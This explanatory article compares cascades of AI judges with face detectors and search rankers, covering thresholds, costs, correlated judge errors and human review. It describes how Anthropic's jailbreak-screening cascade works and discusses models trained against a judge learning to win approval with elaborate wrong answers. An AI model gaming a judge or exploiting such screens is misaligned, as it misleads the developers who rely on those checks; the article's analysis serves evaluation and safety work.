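Li and colleagues used 96 labeled pairs to find the lowest threshold at which the cascade's accuracy stayed within two points of Astra's. That threshold was 0.9. They had fixed this selection rule before seeing any results on the 1,610 test pairs, and they did not change the threshold afterwards. Most of the test pairs came from RewardBench, a set of fairly ordinary comparisons, and the rest from JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

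| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | Astra alone | Pairs passed to Astra | Fee, compared with Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench, 270 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All 1,610 | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than Astra alone, at 41% of the fee. The whole gain came from RewardBench, and errors in the benchmark's labels may explain some of it. The two judges disagreed on 29 of the 400 RewardBench pairs in a sample. A person who checked those 29 without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts sided with Astra on 17 and with JEV on 5. It is safer to conclude that the cascade kept Astra's accuracy than that it improved on it.

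The fee fell by a smaller percentage than the number of calls to Astra, because harder pairs cost more to judge and the cascade sent a larger share of them to Astra. The figures in the table imply that the JudgeBench pairs, 17% of the total, would account for about 37% of the fee if Astra judged every pair. The pedestrian detector's late stages had the same problem with the windows that reached them.

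When Li and colleagues ran the cascade live on 510 of these pairs, half the verdicts arrived within 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for Astra alone. Pairs that went to Astra took slightly longer than they would have without JEV, because they went through both judges.

### How many labels does the threshold need?

The same rule failed with a different fallback, GPT-5.6 Sol. It chose a threshold of 0.7, and at that threshold the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 labeled pairs had come from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

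Li and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter rule. For each labeled pair, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the fallback is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The rule accepts a threshold only if

mean of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labeled pairs. Like Jung and colleagues' upper bound, this allows for bad luck in a small sample. On one set of 100 labeled pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which satisfied the old rule. The new rule put the possible loss at 4.3 points and moved the threshold to 0.95, which lost nothing.

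In repeated simulations, thresholds chosen by the old rule lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials, regardless of the number of labels. The new rule reduced that share to about 5% with 96 labels, and to 0.6% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

### A live test where the cheap judge was weak

Li and colleagues then tried the new rule on two new sets of difficult pairs, again fixing the whole procedure beforehand. Applied to 100 labeled pairs from each set, the rule gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The cascade then judged the other 570 pairs live.

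JEV alone scored 76.1% on these pairs, and Astra scored 90.2%. The cascade also scored 90.2% and matched Astra exactly on each set. But it passed 74% of the pairs to Astra, so it saved only a quarter of the fee and almost no time. Keeping the threshold at 0.9 would have saved 38% of the fee and lost half a percentage point of accuracy.

A cautious threshold therefore protects accuracy when the cheap judge is weak, but it loses most of the saving. In the extreme case, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested CLM, an open model, as the first judge on several benchmarks. The cascade passed 92% to 100% of the items to the stronger judge, and choosing the same number of items at random worked about as well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which compared 14 fast decision models, likewise concludes that passing items to a stronger judge becomes worthwhile when the first judge is strong and its confidence is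 accurate.

### Pairs on which confidence misled

JEV was most often confidently wrong when the worse answer was written more elaborately. Li and colleagues tested this with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in several styles. JEV scored 85.4% when both answers had the same style and 76.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate. Astra's score fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

A threshold catches fewer of these errors. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of pairs when the better answer was more elaborate and on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. At that threshold, the cascade would be one point less accurate than Astra on the second kind of pair. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would remove this loss but send 76% of the pairs to Astra. Pairs of this kind resemble faces with hidden eyes in the Viola–Jones detector, because both distort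 the signal that the first stage relies on.

Confidence was useless for one task, deciding whether a general answer contained invented facts, without any document to check it against. JEV was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was no higher on correct verdicts than on wrong ones, so no threshold could separate them. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 56.0% with an average confidence of 0.96, so it would not have been a useful fallback either.

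The fallback judge must also be right where the cheap judge is wrong, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that other judges repeat nearly all of the errors JEV makes with high confidence.

### A safety screen shaped like a face detector

Some AI screening systems are rejection cascades instead. Anthropic checks conversations with its Claude models for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nearly all traffic is harmless, just as nearly all the image windows a face detector checks contain no face.

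*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and either clears it or passes it to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. Because the small classifier can't block anything by itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains. Viola and Jones accepted a 50% false positive rate in their first stage for the same reason.

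The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The best way to save money was therefore to make the first stage cheaper, unlike in the earlier example of a judge cascade that ended with people, where the last stage cost the most.

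The next version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers Claude already produces internally as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small language model would need about 8 billion. Like the integral image in face detection, the probe reuses work the system does only once.

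With the probe, the screen needed about an eighth as much computation as the earlier two-stage version. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges (5.5%) to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 50 (0.05%) for refusal.

When an exchange reaches the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so strong evidence from the first stage still counts, as it does in a soft cascade. Unlike a face detector, the probe keeps checking while Claude writes. An exchange that looks harmless at first can still go to the second stage if later text looks suspicious, so a decision not to escalate is final only when the reply is complete.

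Today's judge cascades resemble the older systems because the idea came from them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes similar probes for Google's models, traces this way of monitoring language models back to Viola and Jones's 2001 work.

### A judge cascade behind a search cutoff

Designers can also combine the shapes. In *Grading the Unannotated*, Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026) needed to grade how well each of 13,939 job skills matched a sentence from a job advertisement. A retrieval model first kept the 2,000 skills most similar to each sentence, which included 96.6% of the skills that people had marked as correct. It dropped "Java", for example, which ranked 3,681st for a sentence that contained the word. Veys and colleagues restored the marked skills, but any other good skill below the cutoff got a grade of 0.

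An LLM judge then asked up to four yes-or-no questions about each remaining skill, and the first "no" set the grade:

1. Does the skill belong to the same field of work? If not, the grade is 0.
2. Does the sentence mention or imply the activity? If not, the grade is 1.
3. Is the skill neither too broad nor too minor? If not, the grade is 2.
4. Does it mean the same as a skill that people had already marked? If not, the grade is 3, and if so, 4.

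Besides letting the judge skip unnecessary questions, these stages made it more accurate. With grades 3 and 4 combined, its grades differed from a human expert's by an average of 0.53, compared with at least 0.65 when the same judge graded in a single step. Matveeva and colleagues' nested rankers had also used stages to give each model a narrower task.

### Matching the parts

The three families differ most in which stage makes the final decision. A face detector accepts a window only after its last and largest stage has checked it, and a search engine's last ranker orders all the results that the searcher is likely to read. In a deferral cascade, most items may never reach the strongest judge. On RewardBench, JEV gave three-quarters of the final verdicts. A developer can find the errors among those verdicts only by checking items that the cascade has already decided, as with the rejects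 in the screen of 100,000 outputs.

The table's last column describes a deferral cascade of judges. Anthropic's screen is the same kind of cascade as the face detector, but it looks for suspicious exchanges instead of image windows that contain a face.

| Part | Face detector | Search engine | Judge cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A square window of a photograph | A page or passage, together with a query | An answer, or a pair of answers to compare |
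| Cheap signal | A few differences in brightness | A score based on shared words, such as BM25 | The cheap judge's confidence in its verdict |
| Exit rule | Reject the window if its score is below the threshold | Drop the page if it ranks below the cutoff | Accept the verdict, whatever it is, if confidence reaches the threshold |
| Irreversible error | An early stage rejects a face | An early stage ranks a good page below the cutoff | The cheap judge is confident and wrong |
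| Unit of cost | Features computed per window | Feature cost per page, or model operations per query | Fee per judgment, plus reviewers' time |
| Final authority | The last stage, for every window accepted | The last ranker, for the pages that reach it | The fallback judge or a person for items passed on, and the cheap judge for the rest |

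## Where does the comparison with AI judges break down?

Viola and Jones trained each later stage of their detector on the windows that earlier stages had wrongly accepted, so it learned to correct their errors. Developers of judge cascades usually combine models that are already trained, so the second model won't necessarily correct the first one's errors.

### Two kinds of judge, the same mistakes

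Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often one kind of judge is right when another is wrong. They compared two decision models that write no text, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

All five judged the same 5,003 pairs, each with one piece of text and one rubric criterion. The pairs came from nine panels, or sets of examples that people had already graded. Two panels had yes-or-no questions about chemistry answers and chatbot replies on health. The other seven mostly used scales of three to five levels for qualities such as an essay's grammar or how interesting a reply was.

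The decision models did well as substitutes for the LLM judges. Each was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much.

Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with scales. The LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 pairs, and 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer.

Some repeats would happen even if the judges erred independently. For example, two judges that both mark essays harshly will often give the same low mark. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch looked at how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer on other pairs with the same criterion and human label. At those rates, independent errors would have produced repeats 50.3% of the time. The LLM judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

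A cascade keeps the first judge's most confident verdicts, so the errors among them would never reach the fallback judge. But even if they had, the fallback judge would have corrected almost none of them.

The overlap also limits how far a cascade can improve on its fallback, because any gain has to come from the items the first judge decides. On a panel of chatbot replies, one cascade used JEV's verdicts for 85.5% of pairs and sent the rest to DeepSeek V4 Pro. JEV was 7.6 points more accurate than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the pairs it decided, so the cascade beat its fallback by 0.855 × 7.6 = 6.5 points overall. The cascade was still right on only 52.8% of pairs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash alone was right on 54.3%.

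Rao and Callison-Burch used the recorded verdicts to simulate many such cascades. Even when they chose the threshold in hindsight, no cascade with an inexpensive fallback beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. They then tried a more expensive model from each of the three companies as the fallback. The largest gain over the best single judge at either price level was 1.7 points, and these models repeated 94.8% of JEV's most confident errors.

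However, the more expensive models were hardly better judges on these panels. Over 27 comparisons with cheaper models from the same families, the median difference was half a point. This is good evidence that a higher price doesn't guarantee a better fallback, but the study did not include flagship models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or test the effect of a much more accurate fallback.

On six of the nine panels, a cascade that started with JEV cost 16% to 48% as much as the best LLM judge and lost at most 1.8 points of accuracy.

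### When a stronger judge can work out the answer

Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, used as a stronger fallback, corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench, where a judge can often work out which answer is right. On logic puzzles, JEV scored 68.4% and Astra 95.9%. Astra had no clear advantage in judging the quality of ordinary chat, where there is no right answer to work out.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* reports an experiment that supports this explanation. GPT-5.6 first wrote a short reference answer to each JudgeBench question, so the decision models only had to check whether a response agreed with it. JEV's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, close to the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 achieved as a judge with reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 65.6% when it answered immediately and 84.0% when it could reason first. Many of the cheap judges' errors on JudgeBench therefore came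 from judging without first working out the answer, and a fallback that works it out can correct them.

Extra reasoning helps a judge less when the labels are people's ratings, because the judge can't deduce from a rubric how interesting a particular group of raters found a chatbot's reply. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, although their fallbacks also differed.

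### Models from different companies share errors

The overlap also appears outside rubrics and JEV. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked among them at random.

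More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and also that LLM judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues found that one reason for these higher scores is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give the same answer itself.

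Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of judges loses in this way. The standard formula is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If r is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if r is 1, they are worth one. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families. In one test, r was 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many judges joined a panel with this correlation, it could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

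The first two tasks in the table are to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The third is to choose which of two explanations better fits a short story.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
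| Choice of explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On the first set, nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The actual judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

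Confidence may not reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions, and models from two companies tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

Correlated errors should be less of a problem when a cascade combines judges of very different strength. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but only 0.07 between those of frontier models and small open models. A frontier model used as the fallback should therefore be able to correct many of a small model's errors. But the small models were right on only about two-thirds of the comparisons, so a cascade that started with one would probably have to forward a large share of its items to the frontier model.

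Judges with correlated errors can still be worth combining. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed each of its members. Errors were less correlated between two configurations from different model families (0.34) than between two from the same family (0.53), so adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt.

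### When the label is an opinion

In face detection, an image window either contains a face or doesn't, apart from a few doubtful cases. But a label for an AI judge is often the average of a few people's ratings, and those people may follow habits that the rubric doesn't mention.

The clearest example in Rao and Callison-Burch's study is a panel of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. JEV matched the human label on only 13.4% of pairs, and 99.5% of its wrong marks were too low. Gemini matched the label on 29.8% of pairs. Adding one level to each of Gemini's marks would have raised its match rate to 59.6%, higher than the 51.4% agreement between two trained raters.

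The rubric distinguishes "many errors" in grammar from "some errors" without giving a number. A judge that compares an essay with the work of native speakers may see many errors where a rater who has read hundreds of learners' essays sees some. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this explanation but did not test it. The Decider is an exception, since it received the same text and matched 47.1% of the labels, and it is unclear why. Rounding also contributed, because nearly half the labels were averages halfway between two levels, which the study rounded up.

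In another panel, the criterion for 18 pairs was whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact, but the conversation contained no such fact. The human label was "yes" for all 18, while JEV answered "no" on 16. JEV's answer is at least as reasonable under the criterion's wording, but it has to count as an error in the study.

With labels like these, a developer can end up paying for a fallback that doesn't help. On the essays, JEV's confidence didn't predict whether its mark matched the label. The best cascade therefore sent 99.9% of the pairs to Gemini, which also marked too harshly. That cascade matched 29.8% of the labels. Raising each of JEV's marks by one level would have matched more than 46%, without a second judge.

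Wrong labels can also hide the value of a fallback. In a study by Li and colleagues of 240 answers to factual questions, JEV made 30 errors and GPT-6 Astra made 32, measured against the original labels. A person then rechecked the answers that either judge had apparently got wrong, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. Against the corrected labels, JEV made 10 errors and Astra made 4. A developer who used the original labels would have seen no reason to forward anything to Astra.

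Disagreement among raters may also explain part of the 96% overlap. On the panels with several raters per pair, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on pairs the raters disagreed on. The judges may have agreed on one reasonable reading while the label reflected another.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch also took 12 of JEV's confident errors from the health panel, where the physicians had been unanimous on 11. The LLM judges still repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated it in about 10. Kohli's labels were the majority choices of 100 people per item, so the habits of a few raters can't explain his results either.

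Search engines are a closer precedent than face detectors here, because search engineers also rely on people's opinions of which pages are relevant. Some AI judging tasks do have firm answers, though, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### Comparisons have no rare class

The Viola–Jones detector is fast mainly because faces are rare, so its early stages can reject most of the image regions it checks. When a judge compares two answers in random order, the first answer is better about half the time. A first stage that could settle only one of the two verdicts would therefore have to send roughly half or more of the pairs to the next stage.

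An early judge in a deferral cascade can settle a comparison with either verdict, but the savings then depend on how many comparisons are easy. Li and colleagues' cascade forwarded 25% of ordinary comparisons and 65% of difficult ones. Even with a free first judge, it could have cut costs by at most a factor of 4 on ordinary comparisons and about 1.5 on difficult ones.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* reports similar results with another fallback, Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, which tests how well a judge can tell whether answers follow instructions, a cascade matched Opus while forwarding 17% of the items to it. On JudgeBench, a cascade that forwarded 60% still scored below Opus, at 92.3% compared with 94.4%.

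Adding more stages may help less than it does in a face detector. The first judge forwards the comparisons on which it has low confidence, and a middle judge may have low confidence on many of them too. Each comparison that the middle judge forwards then incurs the charge for an extra call.

The lack of a rare class makes a judge cascade easier to check. On ordinary comparisons, JEV was wrong on 20 of the 1,130 verdicts it gave with a confidence of at least 0.9. A person who checked 300 of these verdicts at random would find about five errors. In the earlier example of a screen for rule violations, only one reject in 4,000 was an error, so a person who checked 300 rejects would usually find none.

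Developers can also save money without early rejection, by running the expensive model first and only once per question. *To Jev or Not to Jev* describes a test in which a judge had to pick a correct response from 16. GPT-5.6 wrote one reference answer for each question, and JEV then compared all 16 responses with it. This method picked a correct response for 90.8% of questions and cost $0.0051 per question. When GPT-5.6 with reasoning judged the responses itself, it scored 91.2% and cost $0.0827 per question.

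Some judging tasks, such as Anthropic's screen for dangerous conversations, do have a rare class, and the face detector remains a good precedent for them.

### Outputs that adapt to the judge

Training a language model on a judge's verdicts makes the outputs that the judge approves more common, including those it approves by mistake. Faces don't change in response to a face detector. Photographs may change as cameras and fashions do, but not in a direction that depends on the detector's mistakes.

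Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers: 700 correct, 250 plainly wrong, and 50 wrong but elaborate. The judge approves 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 60% of the elaborate wrong ones. The developer trains the model on the approved answers, and the new version produces the three kinds in the same proportions as that training set.

| Kind of answer | First version | Approved | New version, per 1,000 | Approved |
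|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 630 | 920 | 828 |
| Plainly wrong | 250 | 25 | 36 | 4 |
| Wrong but elaborate | 50 | 30 | 44 | 26 |

Only 8% of the model's answers are now wrong, down from 30%, but the judge catches a smaller share of the wrong answers. It approved 55 of the first version's 300 wrong answers, or 18%, and it approves 30 of the new version's 80, or about 37%. If the judge approved elaborate wrong answers more often than correct ones, the elaborate wrong answers would also become a larger share of all answers.

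A deferral cascade is especially vulnerable when a model is trained against it, because training favors wrong answers that the first judge confidently approves, and these never reach the fallback. A confidence threshold that was safe for the first version of the model may therefore be too low for the new one.

AI judges can be swayed by elaborate writing. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, JEV's accuracy was 12.9 points lower when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, and the accuracy of the other 13 decision models fell by between 15 and 33 points. A model trained on these judges' verdicts could gain approval by writing more elaborately, whether or not its answers improved.

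A threshold can sometimes still work after the models change, as it did in Jung and colleagues' test. But the new models there had not trained on the cascade's own verdicts, so the test was easier than one with models that had.

Web spam is the nearer precedent. A higher rank brought a website more visitors, so some owners filled their pages with popular search words, and later bought or exchanged links, because search engines used both as signs of a good page. Engineers had to keep revising their rankers as the pages changed. BM25, for instance, limits the credit for repeating a word, but a page can still gain by including many different search words.

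Training can find a judge's weaknesses faster than website owners could find a search engine's. An owner had to guess at the formula and wait for the ranking to change, while a model in training may receive a verdict on every output. But an AI developer controls the training, which is more control than a search engine has over the pages it ranks. The developer can stop the training, collect new human labels, or evaluate the model with a judge that wasn't used in training. A separate judge is only a partial check, because it may share the first judge's errors and approve the same bad answers.

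People may also try to deceive a judge deliberately, and judges differ widely in how well they resist.

### People as the last stage

Putting people at the end of a cascade doesn't guarantee a correct final decision. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each rater's mark with the rounded average of the other raters' marks on six of their panels. The two matched 51% to 73% of the time, depending on the panel. The trained essay raters' marks were within one level of each other 98% of the time, but a one-level difference matters if it decides whether an output passes.

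Some decisions remain difficult even with careful checking. JEV and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on 69 JudgeBench items, and the person who reviewed those items for Li and colleagues could not decide between the two on 11 of them.

Several people can correct one another better than several models can, because their errors are more independent. Kohli estimates that human annotators provided 5.8 effective votes on the first set of sentence pairs, compared with 2.2 for the nine AI judges. This independence may be just as valuable as people's greater accuracy, which is the usual reason for adding them.

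Human reviewers can easily miss more violations than the earlier stages do. In the example of 100,000 outputs, the two judges missed 69 violations and sent 931 to people, along with 1,980 clean outputs. If reviewers missed 10% of those 931 violations, they would let through another 93. At two minutes per output, the review would take 97 hours, so some reviewers would probably get tired and miss more.

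An earlier verdict may sway a later reviewer. Suppose a reviewer who starts from scratch corrects 80% of the judge's mistakes. If the reviewer sees the judge's verdicts first and accepts a quarter of them without checking, the reviewer corrects only 0.75 × 80%, or 60%, of the mistakes.

The agreement figures above don't measure this effect, because the raters in Rao and Callison-Burch's panels had never seen JEV's verdicts, and Li and colleagues hid both judges' verdicts from their reviewer. A developer can also hide the verdict, but the reviewer then loses any useful explanation the judge gave. To test whether hiding it improves accuracy, the developer could show the verdict to a random half of the reviewers and compare the two groups' accuracy on items with known answers.

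Testing staged AI judges requires cases with known answers, because people often supply the labels as well as the final decisions. If reviewers' decisions count as the truth, the last stage will appear to make no mistakes, and an AI judge that correctly disagrees with them will appear to be wrong.
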